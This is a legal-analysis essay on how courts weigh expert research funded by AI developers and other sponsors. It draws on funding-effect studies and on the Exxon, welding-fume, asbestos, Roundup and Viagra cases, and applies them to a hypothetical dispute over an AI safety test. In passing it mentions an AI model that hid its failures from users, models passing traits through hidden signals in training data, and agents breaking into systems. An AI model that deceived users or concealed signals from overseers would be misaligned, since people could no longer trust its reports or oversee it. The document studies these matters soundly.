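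Access agreements and paid evaluations carry more risk. OpenAI's protocols for its on-site assessors cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes and "responsible disclosure periods". A disclosure period normally gives a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it in public, and if it has an end date, it delays a paper without blocking it. A contract for a paid evaluation often makes the report confidential to the client, so the client can block publication unless the contract gives the evaluator a right to publish. A company can also decline to renew access after an unwelcome paper, and that possibility may make a researcher cautious even if the agreement guarantees the freedom to publish.

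### How dependent the expert is

None of these channels shows that a particular expert depends on developers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The companies' share is probably too low, because it is based on researchers' voluntary acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier study of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals, 59% of which had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. That figure is much higher than 10% partly because it counts authors' ties rather than grants for the paper.

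The experts whom lawyers most want to call may have more industry ties than their colleagues. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals for authors' recent funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found that 49% of the articles had such a tie, although only 21% of the 1,210 authors did. The ties were concentrated among prominent researchers, and those with six or more articles in the sample almost always had at least one. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules would have covered. An undisclosed grant gives a cross-examiner a stronger point than a disclosed one, because jurors may wonder why the expert left it out.

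An expert can reply that the laboratory would survive without any one developer's support, or that the work in question needed no help from developers. Studies of public models can be cheap. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used about $70 from a Swiss public grant to pay for model access, and received no money, computing or access from AI companies. The checklist completed for the paper tells researchers to disclose free computing and model access even if they believe it did not affect their work.

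That reply would only partly help Expert A. Running the safety test on public agents may be cheap, but A also needs records of what customers' agents later did, which developers usually own. A lawyer who wants to show dependence should therefore ask what the laboratory could not have done without the defendant, as well as what percentage of its budget came from the industry.

### Which findings help a developer

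Expert A's funders could want different findings. If the test was unsound, the defendant was not careless in skipping it, and every other developer that skipped it benefits too. But a developer that already ran the test may prefer a ruling that careful companies run it, because its competitors would then face the same cost. Before telling jurors that "the industry" paid for A's opinion, the claimant's lawyer should find out which funders had run the test.

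Defenders of Kozinski's approach, among others, reply that a company has its own reasons to want the truth. This works well for research the company used to decide whether to release a product. It is weaker for a paper that appeared after the break-in, when the company could no longer prevent the damage and an honest finding could only add to its liability.

A company may also gain from sponsoring research whatever the result. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. If a developer mainly wants to look responsible, obviously slanted papers would defeat that purpose. The lawyer then has to explain why the company would risk its reputation for one favourable result.

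Some people in the field suspect that companies want favourable results. A policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that developers have business incentives to make their models seem extremely robust. Other participants questioned how neutral and rigorous the industry's research is. These remarks show that lawyers did not invent the concern, but the remarks are opinions about incentives, and a developer can have an incentive to seek favourable results without getting them.

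### Evidence that money shifts findings

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor's interests. The best evidence for it comes from medicine, where thousands of trials test whether a treatment works and most state who funded them.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways, and together they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies find that a drug works,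 a ratio of 1.27 means about 64% of sponsored ones do. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They could say little about whether sponsorship changed the reporting of harms, because only four papers covered it and the confidence interval was wide (0.64 to 2.93).

An expert will often answer a question about money by asking jurors to judge the methods instead. The Cochrane review weakens that answer. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias. A company might, for example, compare its drug with too small a dose of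 a competitor's and do everything else properly. The explanation may also be more innocent, since companies tend to pay for trials of products they already have reason to believe in, which would raise their success rate even if every trial were fair.

The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.98, based on six papers). A lawyer who finds nothing wrong with an expert's data should check whether the expert's summary matches them.

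Mixed funding may weaken the link between industry money and results that favour the sponsor. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found such results in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those it funded jointly with others. The most cited trials are not typical, because doctors often cite trials of successful new drugs, but the difference is some help to an expert whose laboratory also has public grants.

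The most extreme figures come from tobacco. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. After controlling for article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, Barnes and Bero found that a tie to the industry was the only factor associated with a conclusion of no harm. The reviews summarised much the same body of research. An expert witness who summarises the literature for a jury does similar work, with similar freedom to choose which studies to stress.

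### Experts who learn which side they are on

Comparisons of this kind cannot rule out that sponsors choose people who already agree with them, but an experiment can. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The setting was realistic. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop on the scoring methods, and weeks later each met an actual lawyer and scored the same four files.

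Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect size was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average score on the prosecution side would be higher than about 80% of scores on the defence side. Not every expert showed the bias, and it was more evident on a scale of psychopathic traits, which requires more judgment, than on a more standardised scale for predicting new offences.

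A later German experiment found a subtler effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an abuse allegation for the defence, the accuser's side or the court. The side made no significant difference to their credibility ratings, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the accuser's statement more than those working for the accuser's side did. More than half were students and the payment was a voucher for a few euros, so they were under much less pressure than a real expert. The result still suggests that a witness can reach an honest conclusion but present the evidence for it selectively.

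Both experiments tested the effect of being hired for one side of a case, not the effect of research grants. A lawyer who cites them against Expert A also undermines Expert B, since the claimant hired B. The experiments are better evidence that witness fees bias experts than that developer funding does, and they support attacking A more than B only if years of grants create a similar loyalty.

Selection may add to the effect before anyone is hired. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in a death penalty case. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court. However, 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty much more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Researchers who distrust AI developers may similarly turn down their money,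 leaving developers to fund people more inclined to trust them. An expert can sincerely reply that they held their views before they were funded. That answers the charge that the grant changed their views, but not the charge that the developer chose them because of those views.

### What carries over to AI safety

Developers can influence which questions researchers study without changing the answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 articles they studied into five topics. They found that industry ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to expose faults in a company's product. They could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had supported people whose interests already matched their own. In AI safety, the equivalent would be many studies of how criminals misuse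 agents and few of how developers could have prevented that misuse.

A gap in funded research matters in court when an expert testifies that "there is no evidence" for a precaution. Jurors need to know whether researchers looked for evidence and found none, or whether nobody paid them to look. The gap matters less when the expert ran the test in dispute and can show the results.

The size of the funding effect is harder to apply to AI safety. Gnewuch and Ruas measured citations, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured ties and topics. Neither group compared the findings of developer-funded and independent researchers on the same safety question, so nobody can derive a ratio from their work. The tobacco figures are a poor substitute because tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was harmful, whereas several AI developers say publicly that their products could be dangerous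 and pay people to find out how.

The effect may be larger in AI than in medicine, for two reasons. First, an independent scientist can usually buy a drug and test it, but cannot test an AI model that its developer has not released. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes the broader point that technology companies control the data scientists need and are also a major source of their funding. Second, safety tests for AI are less standardised than drug trials, so researchers have more choices to make. Murrie and colleagues' results suggest that bias grows when people have more room for judgment.

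Other features of the field should make the effect smaller. Many grants fund general methods rather than evaluations of the sponsor's product, so it may be unclear which result the sponsor would prefer. When a researcher publishes a result about a public model, another laboratory can often repeat the work within days, whereas a drug trial may take years to repeat.

### Findings against the funder's interest

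The best evidence that a developer-funded expert is independent is a history of findings the funder would not have wanted. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme have reported that AI agents could find $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in programs that hold digital money. Others in the programme found that language models can pass traits to one another through hidden signals in training data. Both papers describe hazards, and Anthropic lists both when it recruits new fellows.

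A cross-examiner could reply that evidence of AI's general dangers may help Anthropic, because the company presents itself as taking those dangers seriously. A paper harms its funder more if it shows that the funder's own product failed, and most if it identifies an affordable precaution that the funder did not take. An expert who has published such a paper about a funder, and then kept the funding, has a strong answer to the charge of dependence, unlike one who has only criticised the funder's competitors.

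### How far to discount the opinion

Even if money shifts findings to some extent, it doesn't follow that jurors should ignore a funded expert. The table uses invented figures to compare an independent researcher with a developer-funded one. Each has studied an AI system and reported that it is safe or unsafe, and the juror starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be either.

| | Independent researcher | Developer-funded researcher |
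|---|---|---|
| Reports "safe" when the system is safe | 90% | 95% |
| Reports "safe" when it is unsafe | 20% | 50% |
| Juror's belief that it is safe after a "safe" report | 82% | 66% |
| Reports "unsafe" when it is unsafe | 80% | 50% |
| Reports "unsafe" when it is safe | 10% | 5% |
| Juror's belief that it is unsafe after an "unsafe" report | 89% | 91% |

By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of Expert A's testimony, a "safe" report leaves the juror about 82% confident of safety if the researcher is independent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20)) and about 66% confident if the researcher is funded by the developer (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50)). A lawyer who tells jurors to disregard the funded researcher's report is therefore asking them to discount it too much.

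An "unsafe" report, by contrast, counts for slightly more when it comes from the funded researcher. The independent researcher is eight times as likely to report "unsafe" when the system is unsafe as when it is safe (80% against 10%), while the funded researcher is ten times as likely (50% against 5%). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and the higher it is, the more the report should move a juror. The funded researcher's ratio is higher because someone who is reluctant to criticise a funder will miss many real dangers but will seldom raise a false alarm.

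This advantage depends on the funded researcher wrongly reporting "unsafe" less often than the independent one. A careless researcher's criticism can be unreliable even when it goes against the funder's interests. If both researchers wrongly reported "unsafe" 10% of the time, the funded researcher's ratio would fall to five and the report would count for less.

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe systems, the invented figures imply that the independent researcher would report "safe" 55% of the time and the funded one 72.5%, or 1.32 times as often. That is close to the ratios Lundh and colleagues found for drugs and devices, so the figures are not wildly pessimistic. But many other error rates would produce the same ratio, and if developers mostly paid for studies of systems that were in fact safer, part of the difference would not be error.

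Jurors should also discount a researcher's findings less as they learn more about the work. The table is for someone who knows only what the researcher reported and who paid for the study. If a laboratory with no developer funding repeats the study and gets the same numbers, jurors no longer have to rely on the first researcher's honesty. They may still have to ask whether both laboratories used a design that favoured the developer, since the usual checks on methods missed that problem in medicine.

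### Cross-examining Expert A

Suppose that Expert A's paper calls the safety test "not yet sound", and that the claimant's lawyer has read the paper, an earlier draft and the laboratory's accounts. A short cross-examination might consist of five questions, to each of which A has to answer yes:

- "Developers provided $2.4 million of the $3 million your laboratory spent last year?"
- "The customer records you used for this study came from the defendant?"
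- "According to those records, the test caught 34 of the 40 agents that later broke into a system?"
- "You sent the defendant a draft before you published?"
- "And the words 'not yet sound' were not in that draft?"

The first two questions establish dependence, but the last three do more harm because they suggest that A's conclusion was harsher than A's results and changed after the defendant saw it.

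On redirect, the defendant's lawyer should ask open questions and let A explain:

- "Where did the words 'not yet sound' come from?" A says that a reviewer for the journal asked for a clearer conclusion, because the test had also flagged 30 of 100 harmless agents.
- "What could the defendant do about the draft?" A says that it had 30 days to comment and no right to stop publication.
- "What else have you published about the defendant's models?" A describes a paper from the year before, which reported that one of them hid its failures from users. The defendant renewed the grant afterwards.
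- "Has anyone else tried this test?" A says that a laboratory with only public funding ran it on different agents and wrongly flagged 31 out of 100.

The reviewer's letter would support A's first answer, and the agreement with the defendant would support the second. The final answer helps A most, because jurors can accept the false-alarm rate without trusting A. The claimant's lawyer would then do better to stop asking about A's funding and ask whether the defendant could have checked each alarm by hand. If so, the test might have been well worth running despite that many false alarms.

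## How courts have weighed research paid for by companies

Judges cannot use statistics about sponsored research to decide how to treat a particular study. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to rely on research that a party had helped to pay for. Trial judges have mostly admitted such research, but have used their powers over documents and the order of a trial to address the company's role in it.

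### Exxon's research on juries

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay about $5 billion in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Exxon hired at least nine academics in the years after the spill, and they published 13 papers, according to Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research*. In its 1997 appeal, the company cited articles arguing that high punitive damages harmed society or reflected the whims of juries, but did not mention that it had paid for them.

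By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the award was down to $2.5 billion. Justice David Souter's opinion cut it to about $500 million, partly because punitive awards were so unpredictable. In footnote 17, which the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?* reproduces, he acknowledged research in which many mock juries considered the same hypothetical case. He listed four works by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and other well-known scholars. Because the research was "funded in part by Exxon", he wrote, "we decline to rely on it". In the footnote, he did not identify any flaw in the studies or say that Exxon had any control over them.

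Many scholars objected that Souter had considered who paid for the research but not the research itself. Lee Epstein and Clarke (2010) argued in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* that courts should apply the standards scientists already use: reliability (whether repeating the procedure gives the same result), validity (whether the study measures what it is supposed to measure) and transparency (whether others can see how the researchers did it). The election law scholar Rick Hasen, quoted by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, called the research "really top notch work" and worried about cases where no other studies address the court's question.

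ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected* reports that other critics said Souter disclaimed the studies but adopted their approach anyway. If so, the studies escaped scrutiny because of the footnote but still influenced the result.

The best defence of the footnote is that the Supreme Court had no good way to test the research. The mock-jury studies reached the justices through legal argument, so no opposing lawyer had cross-examined the researchers or gone through their data. Exxon stood to save billions of dollars if the Court accepted that juries were erratic. Souter could also easily do without the studies, because he had statistics on real juries' awards. This defence justifies caution on appeal, but it is much weaker at trial, where the other side can question a witness and ask for the data.

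In the footnote, Souter described what he would rely on himself. He set no rule about what a trial judge may admit, and the footnote has had little visible influence on how courts handle sponsored research at trial. In the later disputes over asbestos, Viagra and Roundup, judges considered what the sponsor had done or whether the data were accurate, and did not reject a study merely because a company had paid for it.

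### Payments to researchers on welding fumes

Four months before the *Exxon* decision, Judge Kathleen O'Malley, a trial judge in Ohio, considered excluding research by paid authors and decided against it. She was managing a large group of federal lawsuits by welders who said that manganese in welding fumes had damaged their nervous systems. Both sides' experts cited hundreds of articles, and the lawyers kept arguing over who had paid the authors.

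In December 2007, Judge O'Malley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio settled the argument with an order in *In re Welding Fume Products Liability Litigation*. Every party had to disclose all its payments to anyone who had written a text on which an expert relied, even if the payments had nothing to do with the text. For example, if a company had paid a neurologist $10,000 for an opinion about a car crash, and the neurologist had separately written about welding fumes, the company had to disclose the payment. A party that failed to comply would probably lose the right to use the evidence.

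The order also covered indirect payments, including those from any organisation that a party belonged to or had given money to. A similar order in an AI case would cover grants from the Frontier Model Forum's fund if the defendant were one of the Forum's member companies. It would cover a philanthropy's grant to Expert B only if a party or a lawyer in the case had some connection to that philanthropy.

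In their disclosures, the defendants listed 49 payees and more than $11 million, while the plaintiffs listed 12 payees and about $520,000. The defendants also gave the court a second list, covering another $1.7 million, that they wanted to keep from the plaintiffs. They argued that the names of consultants who would not testify were part of their lawyers' confidential preparation for trial.

That argument failed during a trial in February 2008. A defence lawyer cross-examined the plaintiff's neurologist using two articles by Yangho Kim, a researcher on the second list. O'Malley gave the plaintiff's lawyer the information about Kim before redirect examination. The lawyer used it in one question, asking whether the neurologist knew that the defendants had consulted and paid Kim before one of the articles appeared.

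A few days later O'Malley explained her reasoning in a second order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered as proof because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. Rule 803(18) makes an exception for published works that an expert accepts as authoritative, partly on the ground that the author of a scholarly work has no bias in any particular case. O'Malley observed that authors the parties had paid were giving "virtual testimony" without meeting that condition.

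Her main example was Warren Olanow, whom she called a highly respected neurologist. The defendants had paid him over $1.6 million between October 1999 and March 2006, when he published at least a dozen articles that experts in the February trial relied on. He then stopped testifying and became a consultant, for another $1.1 million. O'Malley thought she could conceivably exclude all his articles. She admitted them for two reasons:

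- The parties had paid so many leading neurologists and epidemiologists that excluding their work would have kept most of the relevant medical evidence from the jury.
- Unless the bias was extreme, she considered disclosure and cross-examination a more precise remedy than exclusion.

O'Malley rejected two arguments that AI developers may also try. The defendants said that some payments came after the articles, but she accepted the plaintiffs' reply that a later payment may be even better evidence of bias, since an author may have written a favourable article in the hope of a consulting contract. A researcher who publishes a paper that suits a developer and joins its staff six months later could face similar questions. The defendants also said that some sums were trivial, but O'Malley answered that even an inexpensive consultation can influence a scientist's opinions. One defence expert, the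 neurologist Howard Hurtig, had testified that a defence lawyer with no scientific training told him her views on welding fumes and that he "incorporated all of that information" into his thinking.

She made no finding that Olanow, Kim or Hurtig had published anything false, or that the defendants had written or edited their articles. She treated payment and consultation as enough to require disclosure, but did not exclude any article on those grounds.

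### Georgia-Pacific's control over its studies

Georgia-Pacific was much more closely involved in the research it paid for. The company once sold joint compound, a paste for sealing the seams between wallboards, that contained chrysotile asbestos. In 2005, facing lawsuits from people with asbestos diseases, it funded studies to help its defence. Scientists recreated the old compound, tested how long its fibres stayed in the body and what harm they did, and published eight studies.

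The plaintiffs asked for the data behind the studies and for the company's internal messages about them. Georgia-Pacific claimed that the material was privileged, which means that a party may keep it from its opponent. A New York appeals court ruled against the company. Justice Andrias (2013), in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, set out how it had run the project:

- Stewart Holm, the company's director of toxicology, worked on the project under its in-house lawyers and was a co-author of nearly all the articles.
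- Holm and a company lawyer suggested revisions to the other two articles in long online conferences. Both articles nevertheless stated that Georgia-Pacific had taken no part in the design, the analysis or the writing.
- Articles led by the toxicologist David Bernstein described the company's support as a grant. In fact there had been no grant proposal, and the company had hired Bernstein by the hour.
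- None of the articles revealed that the company's lawyers had reviewed the manuscripts, or that Bernstein had testified for another asbestos defendant.

Georgia-Pacific later published corrections, but these still left out its lawyers' part in the work.

The court's two orders rested on different grounds, and the first concerned the internal messages. A client's communications with a lawyer lose their privilege if they helped carry out a fraud or similar wrong. A judge can read the messages privately before deciding whether they did, and to do so needs only a reasonable, good-faith belief that they may reveal such a wrong. Andrias held that the false and incomplete disclosures met this standard. He did not find that Georgia-Pacific had committed fraud. The official who had already read the company's correspondence with outside consultants had found it privileged.

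The second order required the company to hand over the raw data, including microscope images and calculations. Georgia-Pacific had admitted that it planned to use the published results in court. Andrias held that it could not rely on the conclusions while hiding data that might undermine them, particularly as the plaintiffs would have had to spend heavily to repeat the studies, if they could repeat them at all. This reasoning would have held even if every article had described the company's role honestly, though honest disclosure would have removed most of the basis for suspecting fraud.

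In a court filing quoted by the Center for Public Integrity (2013), Georgia-Pacific maintained that it had "properly commissioned" the studies and disclosed its role, and that their peer reviewers had no connection with the company. Peer review is a partial answer, since reviewers could assess the methods in the manuscripts. But reviewers who read that the sponsor had played no part in the writing had no reason to look for its influence. Schachtman Law's *A Cautionary Tale on How Not to Sponsor a Scientific Study* (2013), although written by a lawyer on the defence side of such litigation, treats the case as an example of what sponsors should avoid.

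Andrias did not decide whether the studies' findings about chrysotile were correct or whether a jury could hear about them. He left both sides free to argue about admissibility later, once the plaintiffs had the data.

### Ghostwriting and the Roundup trials

In 2017, people who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for their cancers obtained internal emails that appeared to show its maker, Monsanto, ghostwriting papers, or writing them for outside scientists to publish under their own names. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an email in which an employee proposed saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing", while the outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro the same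 way. That review had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who managed the federal Roundup cases, divided the trial of Edwin Hardeman's claim in two in *Hardeman Pretrial Order Bifurcation 1.3.19* (2019). Jurors would first decide whether Roundup had caused Hardeman's cancer, and only then consider Monsanto's conduct. Evidence that the company had tried to influence regulators and public opinion was relevant to punitive damages and some questions of liability, he wrote, but was "mostly a distraction" on causation.

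Hardeman won the first phase without most of that evidence. Monsanto then challenged the causation finding, and Chhabria upheld it in *Hardeman Pretrial Order 7.12.19* (2019). He agreed that one of Hardeman's experts had overestimated Hardeman's exposure to Roundup, but the true figure was still far above the threshold in most of the population studies. In the second phase, the jury awarded $75 million in punitive damages. Chhabria reduced this to $20 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result. Chhabria recalled in *Delmore-Barton v. Monsanto Company* that the size of the award reflected evidence that Monsanto cared more about suppressing safety inquiries than about whether its product was safe.

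Dividing a trial this way protects a defendant from jurors who might treat bad conduct as proof of a bad product. But when an expert relies on a ghostwritten article, it can also keep jurors from learning who wrote it, which they need to know to judge how much the article supports the expert's opinion. Chhabria's word "mostly" could allow evidence of authorship for that purpose.

Alva and Alberta Pilliod presented both kinds of evidence in a single California state trial. Each had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of spraying Roundup, and the jury awarded each of them $1 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced these awards to about $25 million for Alva and $45 million for Alberta, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced awards in *Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021).

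Monsanto argued that its contributions to the articles were either acknowledged or too small to mention, and that nobody had shown the studies to be inaccurate or to have swayed a regulator. The court held that jurors could still infer that the company had manipulated scientific debate with conscious disregard for public safety, so even an accurate article could count against Monsanto when jurors considered punitive damages.

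Besides ghostwriting, the case for punitive damages concerned Monsanto's dealings with James Parry, an expert on genetic damage whom the company asked to review four unfavourable studies in the late 1990s. Parry reported that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, could damage genes, and recommended further research. A Monsanto manager, William Heydens, wrote to colleagues that the company needed someone "comfortable" with glyphosate's profile who could influence regulators. He added, "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests." Monsanto carried out some of the studies but did not send Parry's reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It presented evidence that Parry later changed his mind at a meeting, though he never said so in writing.

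Parry's case shows a form of company influence that would not appear in a grant record. Monsanto's payment did not stop him from criticising its product. But the company could keep his reports private, look for another expert with a more favourable view, and share that view with outsiders instead.

A jury would find it harder to separate the science from the defendant's conduct in the case of Experts A and B than in a Roundup case, because the dispute is about whether a careful developer would have run the safety test. If the defendant had secretly rewritten a paper to make the test look unsound, that would damage Expert A's credibility and also suggest that the defendant knew the test worked. A judge would have little reason to save such evidence for a later phase of the trial.

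### The retraction of the glyphosate review

The 2000 review stayed in the scientific literature for eight years after the emails became public, and other papers kept citing it. In July 2025 two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked the journal to retract it. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him before. He published the retraction that November.

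Van den Berg objected that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without credit, and that its conclusions about cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. The notice, quoted in Nestle (2026), also stated that the authors "may have received financial compensation from Monsanto" without disclosing it. The EPA said its new assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

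Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, answers the evidence of ghostwriting by pointing out that the review thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions". Williams's medical college investigated in 2017 and reported no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. The acknowledgement told readers that Monsanto had helped, but the email describes writing the text, which is much more than making "contributions" to a discussion.

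In July 2026, 66 scientists called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg had shown no scientific flaw. They wrote that the missing cancer studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have seen them, and that the review had disclosed this gap. Later reviewers who had access to those studies reached the same conclusion as the review.

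Some of the support they cite is less independent than it sounds. Helmut Greim led one of the later reviews and also signed the editorial. Williams was the first author of another, published in 2016, which the journal corrected in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. The assessments by European and American regulators are better evidence because the regulators examined the underlying studies themselves. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The retraction therefore removes one summary of the evidence but does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer.

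Borgert and colleagues also attacked their critics' funding, noting that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they linked to litigation campaigns against industry, had paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. That gives readers a reason to check the research for exaggeration, but it does little to weaken the central claim about authorship, because the main evidence is a Monsanto employee's email, which is now public. Similarly, ten of the 66 signatories disclosed interests related to glyphosate, but that doesn't answer their point about the competitors' studies.

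### When plaintiffs' lawyers pay for the science

Companies usually spend more on research than the people who sue them, as the lists of payments in the welding cases suggest, but plaintiffs' lawyers fund research too. In those cases they paid the neurologist Brad Racette to examine welders for signs of movement disorders. Racette later stopped taking their money and published an article on the subject with unrelated funding. The defendants still demanded his data and details of his past payments, and O'Malley made him produce a great deal of material. Racette complained in a medical journal that this took time from his research.

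O'Malley used the episode against the defendants. Their own lawyer, Nathan Schachtman, had replied to Racette in the journal that "basic norms of science favor openness". She thought the same principle had to apply to Olanow, especially because he, unlike Racette, had not cut his ties to the lawyers.

The same lawyer's website, Schachtman Law, gives another example. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a judge set up a "common benefit" trust to reimburse plaintiffs' lawyers for work that benefited all the plaintiffs. Some of the money supported the Project on Scientific Knowledge and Public Policy, a group of academics who wrote about how courts use science. Schachtman objects that the trust was a device for financing litigation. He is an advocate for the other side, but he identifies a real problem with disclosure, because a reader who sees only the trust's name in an acknowledgement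 may not realise that the money came from lawsuits.

Laboratory errors can also make research for plaintiffs unreliable. In *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2009), the parents of a girl with autism blamed the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. They relied on tests by Unigenetics, an Irish laboratory that had reported measles virus in her gut. Claimants' lawyers in a British vaccine lawsuit had used the same laboratory. The genes of measles virus are made of RNA, but the test could detect only DNA, so technicians first had to convert the RNA into DNA. A molecular biologist testified that the laboratory had obtained positive results even without this step, which meant that it was detecting stray DNA. The special master who heard the case found the results unreliable, a finding that would have been the same if a vaccine company had paid for the tests.

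### The Viagra study

In the Viagra litigation, a study passed the usual checks on its origins but failed because of its data. Men who had lost vision after taking the drug sued its maker, Pfizer. Their best evidence was this study, published in 2006 by the epidemiologist Gerald McGwin and colleagues. It compared 38 men who had a form of optic nerve damage with 38 who did not. Overall, the men with the damage were not significantly more likely to have used Viagra or a similar drug, but the study found a link among men who had already had a heart attack.

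Judge Paul Magnuson, of the federal court in Minnesota, admitted McGwin's opinion in 2008. The study had been peer reviewed and McGwin had not done it for the lawsuit, which answered the question Kozinski had asked when *Daubert* returned to his court. Pfizer then obtained the original survey forms and compared them with the electronic data. McGwin and colleagues had counted some men as having used the drug before their eye trouble began, although the forms showed they first took it afterward. The article also misdescribed the statistical methods.

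Magnuson reversed himself in 2009 and excluded the opinion insofar as it rested on the published study. He reasoned that peer review and publication mean little if the underlying data are wrong, even for research that predates a lawsuit. The ruling did not depend on McGwin's motives. Pfizer succeeded by comparing two sets of dates, and might have achieved much less by questioning him about his witness fee.

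### Expert A's paper under these decisions

How a judge treated Expert A's paper on the safety test would depend largely on what the sponsor did. Suppose first that the defendant gave A's laboratory a grant, A disclosed the grant in the paper, and the defendant did nothing else. Under O'Malley's approach, the claimant's lawyer could learn the amount and ask A some questions about it on cross-examination. The claimant could also cite *Exxon* and ask the judge to disregard the paper, but would struggle to explain why a trial judge who can examine A's data should follow a court that could not.

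The claimant's position is stronger if the defendant's staff revised the paper but the paper states that they had no role. The false statement is a better ground for demanding internal messages than the revisions, because scientists often accept comments from outsiders and say so. A's 30-day comment period would look ordinary if the paper clearly disclosed it. The same comments would look much worse if a company lawyer had sent them and A had left them out of the acknowledgements.

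Suppose instead that the defendant paid three laboratories to study the test and only A's unfavourable results were published. Everything in A's paper could be true, and A may not know about the other two studies. The claimant would have a stronger complaint against the defendant than against A. Jurors should still give A's paper less weight, because the defendant could choose which of the three results to release.

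An error like McGwin's would be more likely to get A's opinion excluded than any of these facts. If A's laboratory had recorded some break-ins under the wrong agent, the test might have predicted behaviour well even though A's figures showed otherwise. The claimant's lawyer would need the raw records to find out, and *Georgia-Pacific* provides a good argument for getting them from a defendant that controls them and wants to rely on the published result.

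## The argument against researchers funded by effective-altruist philanthropies

Expert B, who says that careful developers were already running the disputed safety test, takes no money from developers. The defence lawyer can still ask who pays for B's institute. The money comes from a few very rich donors, some of whom think AI could cause a catastrophe. Opponents then charge all at once that B depends on the donors, belongs to their movement and shares its beliefs. The law treats these three charges differently, and an expert may be open to one but not the others.

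### Where the money comes from

The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell, which mostly recommends charities working on health in poor countries, reports that Coefficient committed $175 million to GiveWell's work for 2026 and expected this to be a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving that year. That would put Coefficient's total somewhat under $1.75 billion. Much of that money has nothing to do with AI, so a person whom a lawyer calls "Coefficient-funded" may work on something unrelated, such as distributing malaria nets.

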